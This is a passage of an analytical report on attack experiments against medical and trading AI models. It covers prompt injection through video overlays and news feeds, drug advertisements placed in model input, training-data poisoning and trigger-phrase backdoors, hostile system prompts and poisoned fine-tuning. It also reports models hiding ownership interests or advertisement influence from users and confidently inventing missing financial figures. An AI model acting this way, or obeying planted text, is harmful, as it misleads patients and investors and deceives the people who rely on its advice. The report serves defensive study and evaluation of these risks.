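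A closer test on bleeding used ten clips with bleeding and ten without. When the overlay falsely reported no bleeding, detection fell from 100% of attempts to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42% for Qwen. When it falsely reported bleeding, Qwen classified clean clips correctly in 3% of attempts, down from 70%. Zhang and colleagues then disguised the false text as a routine readout from the surgical equipment. Accuracy for o4-mini-high was 50% with both the disguised and the conspicuous text, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still detected bleeding in 93% of attempts. With ten clips and three runs each, Gemini's fall from 100% to 93% amounts to two wrong answers, which is weak support for the paper's statement that disguised overlays caused clinically relevant declines in every model.

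In a final experiment, the models had to describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before giving a verdict. The attack made these descriptions less accurate too. For example, the share of o4-mini-high's flow descriptions that were correct fell from 73% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues infer that the false text disrupts perception as well as overriding the conclusion. The evidence fits another explanation equally well, which is that a model may reach a verdict after reading the overlay and then describe the scene to match. This is hard to rule out because Ri and colleagues found that a model's first internal state often predicts whether it will refuse. Step-by-step description did not reliably protect the models. Under attack, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

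### Advertisements and false notes

A model can be influenced without anyone breaking into it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced plans to put advertising in ChatGPT. *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence* (Omar et al., 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health*) examined how drug advertisements might affect models' recommendations. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes the design. Physicians wrote 33 clinical cases, and 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received each case either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled advertisement for one of the possible drugs, with everything else unchanged. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it.

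The advertisement's effect differed widely between companies' models. Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, a physician's summary of the paper, reports that it increased how often models chose the advertised drug by more than 20 percentage points in all three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. It had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. In four combinations of model and case, two of which involved dapagliflozin for heart failure, the model never chose the drug without the advertisement and always chose it with the advertisement.

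The advertisements shifted the models' choices among acceptable treatments, but they did not make the models recommend worthless supplements and did not clearly increase the choice of inferior drugs. A test that only checks whether an answer follows the guidelines would therefore miss this effect. Patients would usually not find out either, because the models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of their free-text explanations, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Jeannot, answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% in other answers, and the models' stated confidence did not change.

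Whether this happens in a real product depends on how the operator builds it. Omar and colleagues placed the advertisement inside the model's input. If an operator shows advertisements beside the conversation and keeps their text out of the input, the effect measured in the study cannot occur, although the advertisements may still sway the patient. The study also used one question per conversation and did not test specialised medical tools.

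False statements in a patient's record are a related problem. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes another study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, which used more than a million prompts and found that leading models can repeat false medical claims in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026), a digest of a Reuters report, adds that errors in discharge notes misled the models more easily than errors in social-media conversations. One account gives the number of models as nine and the other as 20, so the 47% in the headline is best treated as approximate. An attacker would need access to the record to plant such a note, but a tired doctor could introduce the same error by accident.

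### Tampering with training

The attacks so far change what a model reads during use, whereas data poisoning changes what it learns.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false information about particular medical topics in The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. NYU Langone, where some of the researchers work, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The paper's supplementary data show that The Pile covers medicine unevenly, with terms for depression, stroke and blood pressure the most frequent and the names of specific drugs among the rarest. A false claim about a rarely mentioned drug may be easier to plant because there would be less correct text to contradict it, though word counts alone cannot prove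 that.

As a remedy, Alber and colleagues propose comparing the medical relationships in a model's answer with those in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and a disease it treats. If a poisoned chatbot recommended a drug for a disease that it does not treat, the check could flag the answer without anyone knowing what caused the error. It could therefore also catch errors from a prompt injection or a forged guideline. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a trade report on the study, the check could catch about nine-tenths of harmful content. The check has trouble with omissions, since an answer that never mentions bleeding contains no false relationship to compare.

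For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.001% of the data is 2.6 million tokens of false text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that one type of attack needs a nearly constant number of planted documents, whereas researchers had assumed that the amount needed grows in proportion to the training set. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the data. The documents taught the models a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was to produce gibberish.

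The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text gave no protection. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that model's training data. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on refusals mixed with examples in which a trigger led the model to comply with harmful requests, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In separate tests with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

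These experiments do not show that 250 web pages can make a medical chatbot give false information about warfarin. A backdoor's trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other text contradicts the planted documents. But correct text about warfarin contradicts a false claim about the drug, and the amount of correct text grows with the training set. A backdoor also stays inactive until someone supplies the trigger, so the attacker needs a second route into the conversation, such as a document that the chatbot will retrieve. Both Alber and colleagues and Souly and colleagues put their text directly into the training data, so it did not have to pass the filters that a developer applies to web pages.

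An attacker can also poison a model later, when a hospital or supplier adapts it to its own needs by *fine-tuning*, a short additional round of training. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares two attacks. In one, the attacker fine-tunes a model on harmful answers and passes it on. In the other, the attacker controls a chatbot's system prompt, which its users cannot see. Both attackers wanted the model to advise against COVID-19 vaccination, order unnecessary scans and prescribe ibuprofen together with warfarin, the combination that endangers the patient in the clinic example. The researchers used summaries of 1,200 discharge notes from intensive-care patients, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The table shows the share of test patients for whom each model recommended the dangerous combination.

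| Model | No attack | Hostile system prompt | Fine-tuning on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (April 2024) | 0.5% | 80.6% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1.0% | 61.2% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 86.0% | 94.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 2.5% | 11.4% | 74.1% |

Recommendations of the vaccine fell just as sharply. GPT-4o's rate dropped from 88% to 6% under the hostile prompt and to 20% after poisoned fine-tuning. PMC-Llama, a medical model, seems to have resisted the hostile prompt because it was bad at following instructions in general. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on a model's ability to follow instructions, and it worked as well on PMC-Llama as on the others.

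The hostile system prompt is an unusual case of prompt injection. A model that obeys it follows OpenAI's order of authority, and fails only because OpenAI's own rules should forbid a dangerous prescription, whoever asks for it. The attacker may be the chatbot's operator, and Yang and colleagues recommend that operators let users see every prompt.

A hospital that receives a poisoned model would have trouble noticing. On MedQA, a set of medical exam-style questions, the GPT-4o version trained to prescribe the dangerous combination scored 80.2%, against 80.8% for a version trained on clean answers. On PubMedQA, which draws on research papers, the poisoned version scored 61.2% and the clean one 67.7%. That gap is hard to attribute to chance, although Yang and colleagues describe the two versions as performing at the same level. A hospital could not make this comparison, because it would have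 only the poisoned version.

Yang and colleagues partly defended against these attacks by rewording each prompt before it reached the model. For GPT-4o, this reduced the attack success rate by an average of 33 percentage points under the hostile prompt and 43 points after poisoned fine-tuning. An attacker who anticipates this defense can include reworded prompts in the poisoned training data, which shrank the reduction to about 10 points for GPT-4o and eliminated it for Llama 3.3 70B.

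The harmful behaviour also needed far more poisoned data than Souly and colleagues' backdoor. It grew with the share of poisoned examples and, for CT scans and X-rays, levelled off only at about 75%. The attack probably needed so much poisoned data because the attacker wanted bad answers for all patients, and every clean example in the training set taught the model the opposite.

### What each attacker needs

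A high success rate is less worrying if the attack requires access that would let the attacker cause the same harm by simpler means. The experiments differ greatly in how much access the attacker needs.

| What the attacker must control | Experiment | Harm possible with the same access, without fooling a model |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's browser, or software between patient and model | Lee and colleagues | Often the same harm, by changing the answer on the screen |
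| An image file or a video feed | Clusmann and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Swapping or blocking the image, which would mislead doctors too |
| The system prompt | Yang and colleagues | The same harm, since an operator can write any answer it likes |
| A model that a hospital installs | Yang and colleagues | Little, unless the files also carry ordinary malicious software |
| An advertisement inside the model's input | Omar and colleagues | Ordinary persuasion of patients and doctors |
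| Documents in the training data | Alber and colleagues; Souly and colleagues | Misleading the few people who read the documents |

In general, a fragile model is most useful for attacks that need the least access to a particular patient or hospital. Someone who controls a patient's browser can harm that patient even without a chatbot, but false medical pages have little influence unless a model learns from them and repeats them to millions of people. Lee and colleagues' result is the most dramatic in the group, but the dangers found in the advertisement and poisoning studies would not exist without the model.

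Success rates alone do not show which attack is more dangerous. The advertisement shifted the average choice by about 13 percentage points among acceptable drugs, while the tampered messages produced dangerous advice nearly every time. But if advertisements reached the models behind a popular chatbot, a small shift could alter the treatment of many people, whereas a browser attack has to succeed on each computer separately. Estimating how many people either attack would affect requires knowing how many would be exposed, which none of these experiments measured. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence about how common such attacks are.

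### From a bad answer to a harmed patient

None of these experiments involved real patients. In Lee and colleagues' conversations, the patient's questions were scripted and stayed the same whatever the model replied. A real woman with morning sickness might recognise the name thalidomide, ask her midwife or close the chat. She might also trust the chatbot enough to skip the script's question about whether the drug was safe.

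The safeguards between a model's bad advice and harm to a patient depend on the drug. Thalidomide requires a prescription, so a doctor and a pharmacist would also have to fail before a pregnant woman could take it. Ibuprofen is sold in supermarkets, so a patient on warfarin could take it within minutes of reading that it was safe. The thalidomide advice sounds worse, but it may therefore be less likely to injure anyone than the ibuprofen advice. The prescription requirement offers less protection if a chatbot takes part in prescribing, as in a programme in Utah.

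With scans and surgical video, a professional normally looks at the same picture as the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that human oversight of the display is not enough, because a surgical team may overlook a disguised overlay. But a surgeon who misses the overlay can still spot the bleeding, which was clearly visible in these clips. The risk is greater for findings that people often miss, such as a small polyp, and in hospitals where staff have come to rely on the model. Randomised studies with physicians can test how far doctors follow a model that is wrong.

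The experiments also tested models separately from the products that contain them. Lee and colleagues refer to "commercial medical LLMs", but they tested six general-purpose models directly through the companies' APIs. A medical product might add safeguards, such as a filter, a drug-interaction check or a nurse who reads the replies, but it might also give an attacker more ways to attack, such as through a weak plug-in or an unguarded library of documents.

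All the tested models are older than the leading models of December 2026. The most recent are the February 2026 versions in the advertisement study, and several others date from 2024. Newer models were not reliably safer in these experiments. Yang and colleagues found Llama 3.3 70B more susceptible than the Llama 2 models and GPT-4o no more robust than GPT-4, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro withstood false overlays better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only repeating the experiments on current models would show whether their rates are higher or lower.

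## Attack experiments on trading and financial advice models

An attacker may need only a public account to mislead a trading agent, because the agent is designed to act on new reports from strangers, often before anyone has confirmed them. The most successful attacks on medical models needed access to a patient's browser or a hospital's systems.

### How an agent turns news into an order

Wang and Saxena built a simple agent, about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini. For each stock and trading day, software assembles recent prices, indicators calculated from them (such as moving averages), the account's current holdings and available money, and a block of news. The instructions tell the model to follow price trends and hold one position at a time. In symbols, the agent is a function

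π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

where m is the market data and x is the text. The action is buy, sell or hold. The last two outputs are prices at which software will later close the position, one to secure a gain and one to limit a loss. Selling a stock that the account does not own is a short sale, a bet that its price will fall. The attacker cannot change m but can add to x.

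Price-prediction models that predate such agents had the same weakness. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes how researchers fooled them by quoting an influential person's tweet and changing a word or two.

### False news and planted instructions

Wang and Saxena collected roughly 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. In the largest test, they added each of 25 fabricated texts and 20 prompt injections to each stock's news ten times. The fabricated texts changed the agent's decision in 61.7% of runs and the prompt injections in 13.8%. No decision changed in 150 repetitions without added text, so random variation does not explain the result.

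False reports of a specific event worked best (79.1%), and vague claims about the market's mood worked worst (50.7%). Two reports of wrongdoing by company executives changed the decision on every stock in every run. Wang and Saxena's explanation is that a command to ignore the trading policy conflicts with the agent's task, whereas false news is the kind of input the agent is supposed to use under that policy.

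The comparison supports only a narrow conclusion because the prompt injections were generic, and a quarter of them targeted tools that this agent did not have. Without those, the rate is 16.2%. One of the five kinds of fabricated text also included an instruction to decide on selected figures alone, though leaving it out would raise the average for fabricated text to 64%. The results therefore show only that crude commands are weak against an agent with a narrow task. Other prompt injections can be effective, as hidden instructions combined with false evidence nearly always worked in Lee and colleagues' medical conversations. The two main tests also covered only two consecutive trading days, so most of the 10,000 decisions repeat a few market situations.

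### The agent's position and the wording of a report

Success rates varied more between stocks than between kinds of text, ranging from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. They also depended heavily on what the agent would have done without the attack. Fake panels of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions on stocks the agent was going to leave alone, but only 12% on stocks it was going to buy, where the real indicators already supported the purchase. False reports of specific events worked in both situations, at rates of 69% and 100%.

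Some of this dependence comes from the scoring. When the agent already owned the stock, attacks never changed its decision, because it was going to sell anyway. False reports of good earnings succeeded 71% of the time, while false reports of bad earnings succeeded only 22% of the time, probably because an agent that owns no shares can respond to bad news by doing nothing, as it was already doing.

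Wang and Saxena also varied the wording of five successful reports. Removing either the named source or the signs of urgency from a report of an executive's arrest cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. Adding a phrase that marked the news as unconfirmed cut success rates by 60% to 80%. They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility more than to the claim itself.

The evidence for this is thin. The experiment used one stock per report and five runs per wording, and the fall to zero occurred for only one report. One of the removed details, a halt in trading, is a factual claim as well as a mark of credibility. A sensible reader would also give less weight to an arrest report that names no source. The danger is that a forger can easily add a source, and the agent cannot check it.

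### When a changed decision is a mistake

Wang and Saxena also count an attack as successful if it changes only the quantity, but 95.1% of successes changed the action, so small adjustments hardly affect the total. It is harder to say whether the changed decisions were wrong.

News helps to predict prices. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4's scores for headlines published after its training predicted both the first price reaction and the later drift. An agent that ignored every unconfirmed report would lose some of that information. There is also no single correct trade to score an agent against, because the same news can move prices in opposite directions, depending on the economy and on what investors already expected, according to *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026).

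In a second test, with 22 false reports of different events, 474 of the 543 successful attacks (87%) produced the trade the attacker wanted. In 60 of the other 69, false bad news made the agent cancel a planned purchase. A careful investor might also do that while waiting for confirmation, but a short sale because of one unconfirmed post is harder to justify. In the main tests, a marker identified the added text as adversarial, but the agent often ignored the marker.

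An attacker can control the direction of a model's trades without losing the customer money, because the market determines whether the trades are profitable. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading in six stocks, with $10,000 of the customer's money and $10,000 of borrowed money. A single false report made little difference. Daily false good news left the customer $1,309 better off on average, mostly because of one stock, but exposed the account to larger drops in value during the period. Daily false bad news cost the customer $309.

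The attacker would need money to trade with to make a profit. This threat model assumes the attacker has none, but real manipulators may have it. For example, people behind a false report about the property company Farmland Partners had bet on a fall in its share price before the report appeared (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025).

### Larger models

Wang and Saxena's agent makes one decision a day from daily prices, so a minute of extra reasoning would hardly matter, and customers could reasonably choose a stronger model. Wang and Saxena defend their choice of a small model by arguing that news loses its value within seconds or minutes, so a slower model would trade too late. They also tested two stronger models on five stocks, using five of the most effective texts and three runs of each.

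| Model | False report of an event | Claims about market mood | Fake indicators | Fake agreement between sources | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o could compare fake indicators with the real ones in its input, but it had nothing to compare a false report of an arrest with. GPT-5 did not act on such reports for two of the stocks. For the other three, its decision changed between 33% and 100% of the time. The fake indicators fooled GPT-5 more often than they fooled either older model, so greater capability did not consistently improve robustness.

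The way a test presents the false text also affects the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the text carried the adversarial marker, but it did change its decision in 46% of runs when the same text appeared unmarked as the first headline in the feed. The rate rose from 34% to 60% for GPT-4o-mini and from 67% to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and stayed at 70% for GPT-4.1-mini. These runs covered only three stocks and the 12 strongest reports, and the text's position changed along with the marker. Even so, a cautious model can appear immune in a benchmark that labels its attacks. None of the tested models is among the leading models of December 2026.

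### Several agents instead of one

Some trading systems divide the work among several copies of a model. Wang and Saxena compared three such arrangements with the single agent, using eight stocks and 200 attacked runs per arrangement.

| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts reporting to an aggregator, then trader | 9% |
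| Three analysts debating for two rounds, then trader | 74% |

The false story appeared in an intermediate report in every run, so the hierarchical systems did not filter it out. Their traders received a hedged summary and usually did not act on it. In the debates, the analysts repeated the story to one another until it looked like a consensus. These rates use the single agent's normal decisions as the baseline. With each arrangement's own normal decisions as the baseline, the aggregator's rate was still only 9.5%, but the debate rate rose to 83.5%.

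The aggregator's result would be more convincing if the study had also tested it with true breaking news. Without an attack, it traded only one of the eight stocks. A system that dismissed every surprising report would resist false news equally well but would be useless for trading on news. Wang and Saxena argue that researchers should judge a defence at a fixed rate of false alarms on genuine news. They estimate the aggregator's rate at about zero, but from ordinary feeds, which do not show how it would treat a true report of an arrest.

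### Why checking the text is not enough

Wang and Saxena argue that no filter can reliably remove false reports before the agent reads them using only the text of a single item. A false report of an arrest can match a true one word for word, so a filter that uses only the text must treat both alike.

Suppose a filter blocks a share t of false reports and a share f of true ones. If forgers imitate true reports perfectly, t equals f for every filter. Otherwise, t − f is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of true and false report text, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. At a distance of 0.2, a filter that blocks 70% of false reports must also block at least 50% of true ones.

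Research described by the University of Colorado Boulder suggests that fake financial articles contain less information and verifiable data than genuine ones, so a filter might be able to detect them. A 30-word post has less room for such differences, and a forger can use a language model to remove them. Short reports of sudden events are therefore probably the hardest fakes to filter, and they were also the most effective attacks in these experiments.

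It does not apply to checks that use other information. An agent could require a filing signed by the company, wait for independent outlets to confirm a report, or limit how much money it trades on any unconfirmed report. Wang and Saxena proposed all of these checks but measured none of them. Each has a drawback, because true stories also begin as unconfirmed reports and an agent that waits loses its speed.

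Checking a report's origin is not enough to catch false news. In 2013, a hacker group called the Syrian Electronic Army posted a false report from the Associated Press's real account, so it would have passed a check on the sender. Requiring confirmation from a second outlet would have delayed trading on the report. The second source has to be independent, since an attacker can post the same story from several accounts.

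### Why other studies report different rates

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, studied headline changes that human readers cannot see. Their trading system combined a price forecast with a language model that scored the tone of headlines and matched them to companies. The attacker altered one day's headlines about one of ten large US companies. In one version, look-alike letters kept the model from recognising the company's name. In the other, invisible text made the model score good news as bad.

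With FinBERT, a small model specialised in finance, the look-alike attack misdirected 99.1% of headlines and the second attack reversed the tone of 65.6%. The financial effect was much smaller. Without an attack, the system earned 19.2% over 14 months, and the two attacks reduced this by an average of 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points respectively. The effect of the look-alike attack ranged from a loss of 17.7 points to a gain of 4.6.

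That range partly reflects how sensitive a simulated portfolio is to any disturbance. The largest loss and the largest gain came from attacks on different stocks on consecutive days in February 2024, near the start of the simulation. Changing one early trade alters the money available for all later ones. The look-alike attack also has the same effect as losing one company's news for a day, which an ordinary fault in the feed could cause.

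Among stronger models, OpenAI's o3 still matched 88% of the altered headlines to the right company, but GPT-5 matched only half. A simple program that restored the original letters stopped the look-alike attack every time, but such cleaning cannot stop a false report written in plain English. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 finance practitioners, and 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause a bad trade, though their opinions do not show how often this happens.

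In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked a trading agent with a program that made small misleading changes to genuine Bitcoin news and learned from the agent's reactions. The program changed the agent's action on 16 of 60 trading days in 2023 (26.7%). Giving the agent a summary of past price patterns reduced this to 11 days, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's main text does not name the model behind the agent.

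The rate was lower even though this attacker could observe the agent's results and also alter part of its prompt. But the false items had to stay close to real news, and they competed with genuine items. They made up 69% of what the agent retrieved. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 69% as the share of false items that reached the agent's decision, which is a different quantity. When Wang and Saxena's false reports described only a shift in market mood, they also succeeded just 26% of the time in the test of different events, so how dramatic the false story is may explain much of the gap.

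Returns were again a poor measure of how much an attack affected the agent's decisions. The agent earned 23.5% without an attack and 22.3% under this one. Three other methods of generating false news changed fewer decisions but raised the return to between 40% and 53%.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker far more access and reported returns instead of a success rate. It tested two kinds of agent on about 100 US stocks over one month. Each agent had $5,000 and paid no trading costs. The *adaptive* agent chose its own tools and steps, while the *procedural* agent followed a fixed sequence. The main text again does not name any model.

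The adaptive agent earned 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with fabricated news. The procedural agent earned 5.8% with fabricated news. Yan and colleagues call this close to its normal result, but it earned only about 1% in the unattacked runs of their other experiments, so the comparison is unclear. In their "prompt injection" test, the attacker rewrote the agent's instructions, and the adaptive agent's return fell from 7.8% to 0.9%. This is compatible with the low rate for prompt injection in Wang and Saxena's study, where the attacker could only add text to the news.

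The most damaging attack falsified what the agents read about their own holdings. The procedural agent kept seeing shares it had already sold, sold them again and again, and lost 61% of its money. The adaptive agent kept seeing no shares in a stock it had already bought, so it bought more. Its return rose from 7.8% to 9.8% because the stock went up, so the attack would seem to have helped if judged by profit alone.

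| Study | What the attacker could change | What the study measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Text in the agent's news, through public posts | Decisions with a different action or quantity | 62% |
| Liu and colleagues | News items and part of the agent's prompt | Days with a different action | 27% |
| Rizvani and colleagues | One company's headlines for one day | Loss of return over 14 months | 3 to 4 points on average |
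| Yan and colleagues | News, tools, instructions or records inside the system | Return over one month | From a 61% loss to a slightly higher gain |

These numbers are not a basis for ranking the agents by robustness, since a system could score badly on one measure and well on another. For an operator, the most relevant difference between the attacks is the access they require. Editing an agent's records requires breaking into the system, which ordinary computer security should prevent, but that security does not protect against a public post that the agent is designed to read. If many agents read the same post, their trades could also move the whole market, an effect that none of these four studies measured.

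### Advice that hides risks or interests

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates agents that trade from *advisory* systems, which make recommendations but leave every action to a person. A customer can question advice before following it, but usually cannot see what the adviser has left out.

*FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether being told of an ownership interest would bias the investment recommendations of 11 models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received price histories and social-media posts about two companies, one whose shares later rose and one whose shares later fell. The system prompt said that the model had an ownership interest in one of them. When the interest switched to the company whose shares later fell, most models shifted their recommendations toward that company, although nobody had asked them to favour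 it.

The models rarely mentioned the interest. GPT-4.1 disclosed it in 6.1% of answers and o4-mini in 2.2%. The highest rate was 14.1%, for the finance model DianJin-R1, but that figure counts mentions in the reasoning it writes before answering, which a customer might never see. Asking the models for transparency increased their bias towards the company in which they had an interest. The drug advertisements swayed medical models in a similarly hidden way.

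Hu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the ownership information as confidential. Many details in a system prompt can reasonably be kept confidential, but a human adviser generally has a duty to disclose such a conflict of interest. The test asked for a choice between two companies, which is less natural than a conversation about someone's savings. It shows that a stake mentioned in the prompt can bias a recommendation, but not how often real operators include one. Outsiders may try to create a similar bias by planting promotional text in an assistant's memory.

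Another part of *FinTrust* removed figures from financial documents and then asked questions that depended on them. The right response was to decline. In 34% of cases, GPT-4.1 mini instead gave an answer and called it certain. Llama 4 did so in 38% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 16%. A customer who receives an invented debt figure may misjudge a company's risk, even without an attack on the model.

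Hu and colleagues also asked models for help with ten kinds of financial crime, including money laundering and insider trading. These crimes would harm people other than the user. Most models resisted requests that were plain, translated into Hausa or disguised as fiction. An automated search for effective wording defeated most of them, but not o4-mini.

Red-teaming by Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2025) addressed misleading advice more directly. According to Yan and colleagues, adversarial prompts led models to conceal material risks, write misleading investment stories and give harmful guidance. A dishonest promoter could use such output in a sales brochure, but could also write the brochure without a model. An ordinary customer would be in more danger if the operator, or someone who had tampered with the system prompt, secretly gave the model similar instructions, because the customer would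 see a confident recommendation with no sign that the risks were missing.

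## Design audits and simulated markets with many trading agents

Several hundred trading agents might crash a stock by all selling it at the same time, but testing this on a real exchange would be irresponsible. Researchers have instead checked whether published designs include protections that would prevent such a sale, and have run simulations of markets in which many agents trade.

### What published designs leave out

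In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic designs for trading agents, selected from 127 candidate papers, on nine criteria. Four criteria cover market shocks, including how fast the agent can react and whether it limits its losses. The other five cover attacks through news, instructions, tools and memory, and the harm a hijacked agent could do to others. Two raters checked each paper for specific features, and fixed rules turned their findings into full, partial or no credit.

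No design earned full credit for any aspect of handling a shock, and 39 of the 60 ratings in that category were zero. No paper described a way to halt trading without first waiting for the language model, and TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. No paper described recording where a news item came from and requiring a second source before a trade. Designs earned full credit on nine of the 75 security ratings, but only because they lacked the vulnerable part, such as a long-term memory.

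A zero means that the paper does not describe a protection, though a company using the design may have added one. Partial credit can be too generous. Designs whose agents debate the news receive it, although *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a separate attack study by Wang and Saxena, found that debate gave almost no protection against false reports.

Seven of the designs have official code. Wang and Saxena had Claude Sonnet 5.5 rate each release three times under the same rules, then checked disputed points against the code. Paper and code received the same rating in 39 of 63 cases. The code was rated higher in 21 cases and lower in three. Ten of the 21 higher ratings arose only because no release can place an order, and the danger returns once someone connects the software to a brokerage account. All three lower ratings went to QuantAgent, whose code omits both the risk agent and the stop-loss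 described in its paper. No release had a stop-loss or a cap on holdings that was enforced outside the model.

The two human raters agreed on 126 of the 135 paper ratings. ChatGPT Deep Research applied the framework to five of the designs and disagreed with the human raters on 24 of 45 ratings, including all ten for foreseeing a crash and reacting to one. The code ratings therefore call for caution, since they also came from a language model, which had seen the human scores. Agreement between the paper and code ratings drops to 31 of 63 if partial evidence counts as none. The absence of hard limits is a firmer finding than any individual score because anyone can check it in the code.

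### How three models responded to bad news

The audit cannot show what the missing protections would cost, so Wang and Saxena built a simulation from the answers of GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none of which is among the leading models of December 2026. They told each model that it held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and had to place one order. They varied the recent price change, whether the holding was new or 3% below its purchase price, and whether the input included an unsourced report that the SEC, the US securities regulator, was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered three times in each of 108 situations.

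When the report was present, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sale was of all or nearly all of the shares. Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the holding was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall when the holding was new, but sometimes sold when the holding was losing money.

Wang and Saxena also tested the models on real hoaxes. In 2000 a fake press release about Emulex, a maker of network equipment, went out through a wire service and cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes. All three models sold everything each time they were given a version of it. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold when given the false Associated Press report of 2013, while Luna nearly always held its shares and usually replied that the report needed confirmation.

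Gemini's response to that report depended on whether the tweet named Barack Obama. When it did, as in the original, Gemini sold 28% of the time, and most of its other replies identified the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the tweet referred to "the President" instead, Gemini sold 96% of the time. Testing a model with a known hoax can therefore overstate its resistance to new ones.

### One headline and 400 sellers

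The simulated market contains one stock with a constant true value of $100 and runs for an hour in one-second steps. Net selling lowers the price, and each share sold lowers it up to five times as much when the market has been volatile. Simple programs called value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below the true value. Each agent holds 300 shares and acts once every 240 seconds, the delay measured for TradingAgents. The agent buys or sells with the probabilities that its model showed in similar situations. Wang and Saxena simulated up to 800 agents, with 50 runs per setting, and counted a price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

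The false report of an investigation lowered the price by only 0.1% in a market without agents. With 100 DeepSeek agents trading, one run in 50 had a flash crash. The share of runs that crashed rose to 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more, every run crashed, whichever of the three models the agents used. With 400, the price fell by about 9.6% on average, then recovered within minutes. An attacker who had sold the stock short beforehand would profit without hijacking any agent.

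The value traders' buying rule explains much of the crash. Steady selling pushes the price down until the value traders buy shares as fast as others sell them, so

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which would lower the price by $2.50. The simulated fall was 2.6%. The 400 agents also hold 120,000 shares, but the 14 in 15 that see the headline sell within about four minutes. They sell 467 shares a second, which would lower the price by $5.83 and is already enough for a flash crash. Their orders also arrive in blocks of 300 shares, which can push the price lower for a few seconds. With 200 agents, steady selling would lower the price by only $2.92, so the crashes in that case depend on the orders arriving in blocks.

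### A deeper crash with no attacker

The agents can also worsen a fall that no attacker caused. Wang and Saxena simulated the Flash Crash of 2010 by selling 220,000 shares in five minutes. The price fell by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. The initial fall left the agents with losses on their holdings, and DeepSeek tends to sell in that situation.

This result depends heavily on the model. The price fall was 10.8% with Gemini agents and stayed at 9.2% with Luna agents, which ignore price changes. Faster decisions deepened the fall, which reached 35.9% when the DeepSeek agents acted every 60 seconds instead of every 240.

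### Why the exchange pause did not help

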